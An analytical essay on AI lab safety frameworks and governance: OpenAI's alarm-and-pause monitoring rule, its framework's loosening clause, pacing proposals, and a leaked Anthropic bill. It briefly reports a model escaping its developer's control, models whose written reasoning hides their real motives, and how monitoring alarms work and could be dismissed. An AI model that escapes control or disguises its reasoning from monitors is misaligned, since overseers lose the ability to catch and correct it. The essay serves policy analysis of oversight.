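The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause has some logic, because holding back a model prevents little harm once a similar one is available. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards.

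Both companies have nevertheless acted on thresholds. According to The Next Web, OpenAI tightened controls in June 2026 as its models neared the top level for biology, and Anthropic did much the same. Axios reports that the Preparedness Framework also required OpenAI to slow work on Astra in August. Tightening controls is a much smaller sacrifice than the long pause that Anthropic had promised before it withdrew the commitment.

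### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI's strictest trigger, which it described on 18 August after the Hugging Face break-in, applies to experiments already under way. Automated detectors watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

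The monitoring is required whenever models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol can use tools during reinforcement learning or tests. After 7 August, the company extended it to all use of Astra with tools.

The alarm rule moves the burden of proof, which normally falls on whoever wants to stop an expensive experiment, to whoever wants to continue it. That person has to show that the alarm is mistaken, and if nobody is sure after half an hour, the experiment stops. An engineer who pauses it is following instructions and does not need to defend a personal judgement, so looking like an alarmist does them less harm. The rule also attaches a response to the warning, as George and Holl recommended.

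Suppose there are 100 alarms, of which five are true. In half an hour, staff can show that 80 of the 95 false alarms are false, so they pause the experiments that set off the other 20. If each pause does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a true alarm does 90, the pauses do 20 units of harm and prevent 450. If staff instead had to prove the danger before pausing, and could do so in time for only two of the five true alarms, the pauses would do 2 units of harm and prevent 180.

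American analysts shifted the burden of proof in a similar way before the invasion of Iraq, which contributed to a disastrous war. Treating doubt as a reason to act would be reckless if the action were an attack, but it is sensible when the action is a pause of a few hours, because a mistaken pause does little harm and staff can reverse it.

The rule still depends on the monitoring. Research, including some by Anthropic's scientists, shows that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says it designed its training to limit this problem. Staff could also start dismissing alarms carelessly if almost all of them turn out to be false, and the researchers the system pages may not want to lose a training run. OpenAI's quick response to the September escape was an encouraging early test.

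### Rewriting the framework as Astra neared the limit

Eleven days after its announcement about Astra, OpenAI described the alarm rule and, on the same day, said that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The company was therefore preparing to change a promise that was just beginning to restrict it.

OpenAI had a good reason to do so. After the July break-in, it wanted the new framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, describing "an incredible feeling of urgency" and the need to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. All the changes OpenAI announced that day made its rules stricter.

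But a company that can tighten its rules during an emergency can also loosen them. The people who decide will be under the most commercial pressure when a valuable model is nearly ready, and their reasons for loosening the rules may sound as responsible as reasons for tightening them. Releasing Astra in September may have been the right decision, but the company that released it had also written the threshold, run the tests and approved the safeguards.

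California's SB 53 provides a partial check by requiring a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. However, OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further than the law requires. OpenAI may therefore be able to weaken those extra promises without giving the state a justification.

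OpenAI could reassure people more by promising that any loosening of its rules would apply only to models it had not yet begun to test. It could still tighten them immediately. In the table of thresholds, the promise would stop the company from replacing a loss of 8 with a loss of 2 after an alarming result.

### Powers that governments might have

A law would be harder for a company to rewrite. In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little human involvement. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the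 next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

The wait does not depend on a warning, so nobody can delay it by arguing about the evidence. If a company takes six months to build each model with the help of the previous one, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight months, and a 90-day wait to about nine. Progress would slow by a quarter to a third. But the wait would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones, and a serious fault might take more than 90 days to find.

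On the same day, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards worked before passing each limit. The proposal applies the principle of the alarm rule to a whole industry, but someone would still have to decide what counts as proof.

The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was very different. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department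 would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a court order could last 45 days.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

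| Proposal or rule | What starts it | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alarm rule | A serious monitoring alert | Staff must show that the alert is false |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A model about to cross a threshold | The laboratory must show that its safeguards work |
| Amodei's wait | A new model that would help build the next | Nobody has to prove anything |
| Leaked October bill | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | The government must convince a court |

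The bill's most serious weakness as a response to warnings is that it requires the risk to be imminent, which rules out acting early, when more of the harm is still preventable. Under the draft, evaluators would have up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the department would then have to prepare a petition. A model that escaped its developer's control could do a great deal in that time. A court is still a useful protection against officials who want to punish a company for political reasons, and Hashim thinks fear of such officials shaped the draft. Congress could reduce both dangers by letting the department order a short halt immediately and requiring a court to review it within days.

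Hashim also prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would set standards for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and might compete to offer the least demanding audits. But he thinks the draft has better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill as a translation of proposals it had already published. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that ideas such as pacing were too new for the company to know how, or whether, to put them into law. Mowshowitz objected that a draft shows lawmakers what a company is prepared to accept. Cimino also conceded that the wording on overriding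 state laws was "not precise enough". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had argued that any such override should be "surgical".

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% at one with $100 million.

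Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. This may be true, but it is a reason to regulate small developers, not an answer to the complaint about cost. A better answer is to exempt small developers from rules meant for the largest models. Rijo reports that the October draft used thresholds of 10^25 operations of training compute and $500 million in revenue, which suggests that its drafters did not intend to cover most small firms. Other laws would then have to address the danger from small models.

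The proposed wait is also weak evidence of capture, because it would mainly delay the companies with the most capable models and might give their competitors time to catch up. The October draft is stronger evidence. It would have made it hard for the government to block Anthropic's models, and its evaluators could have been cheap and undemanding. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, and Hashim thinks it asked for too little. Both could be right, because a law could burden small companies and still fail to restrain large ones.

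Some people who want strict rules are also suspicious of Anthropic's role. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set the pace. This is an argument for having public officials write the triggers, with advice from companies that know the technology.

Sacks would rely on other incentives. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the laboratories in September that they could slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline AI. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful before it releases a model. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest harms.

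VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may still resist. If Chernobyl and the ozone hole are a guide, a finished bill would be useful even if it failed at first, because legislators could return to it after the next serious incident.

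### The record that would settle the matter

In the known cases, companies acted after a trigger fired, but the promise may not have caused the action. OpenAI might have slowed Astra without a framework. To find out, researchers would need to compare how companies responded to similar alarms with and without a promise attached. The alarm rule is the easiest place to start, because OpenAI should have records from before and after August. If staff had paused after 5 of 20 unresolved alarms under the old procedures and after 18 of 20 under the new rule, that would be good evidence that deciding in advance helped. Researchers would have to check that the company had not also made its detectors less sensitive.

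Decisions about whole models are rarer, so each one needs a fuller record:

- the exact wording of the promise when testing began, and every later change to it
- the test result that reached the threshold, and who saw it
- what the company did, how long it did it for, and what it lost
- whether a competitor had already released a similar model.

Researchers should count a promise as broken if the company went ahead in violation of the original wording, even if it had changed the wording first. Otherwise a company could keep a perfect record by amending every promise it was about to break. Researchers should separately count promises that a company withdrew before any trigger was met, as Anthropic did in February, since nobody knows whether the company would have kept them.

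The most informative case would be one where the promise was the only strong reason to stop. For example, a company's model might reach a threshold when a competitor is already selling a similar model and the company's own executives think the danger is probably small. The commitment would have changed what they did if they delayed the model because they had said they would, rather than publishing a revised framework that week and releasing the model.
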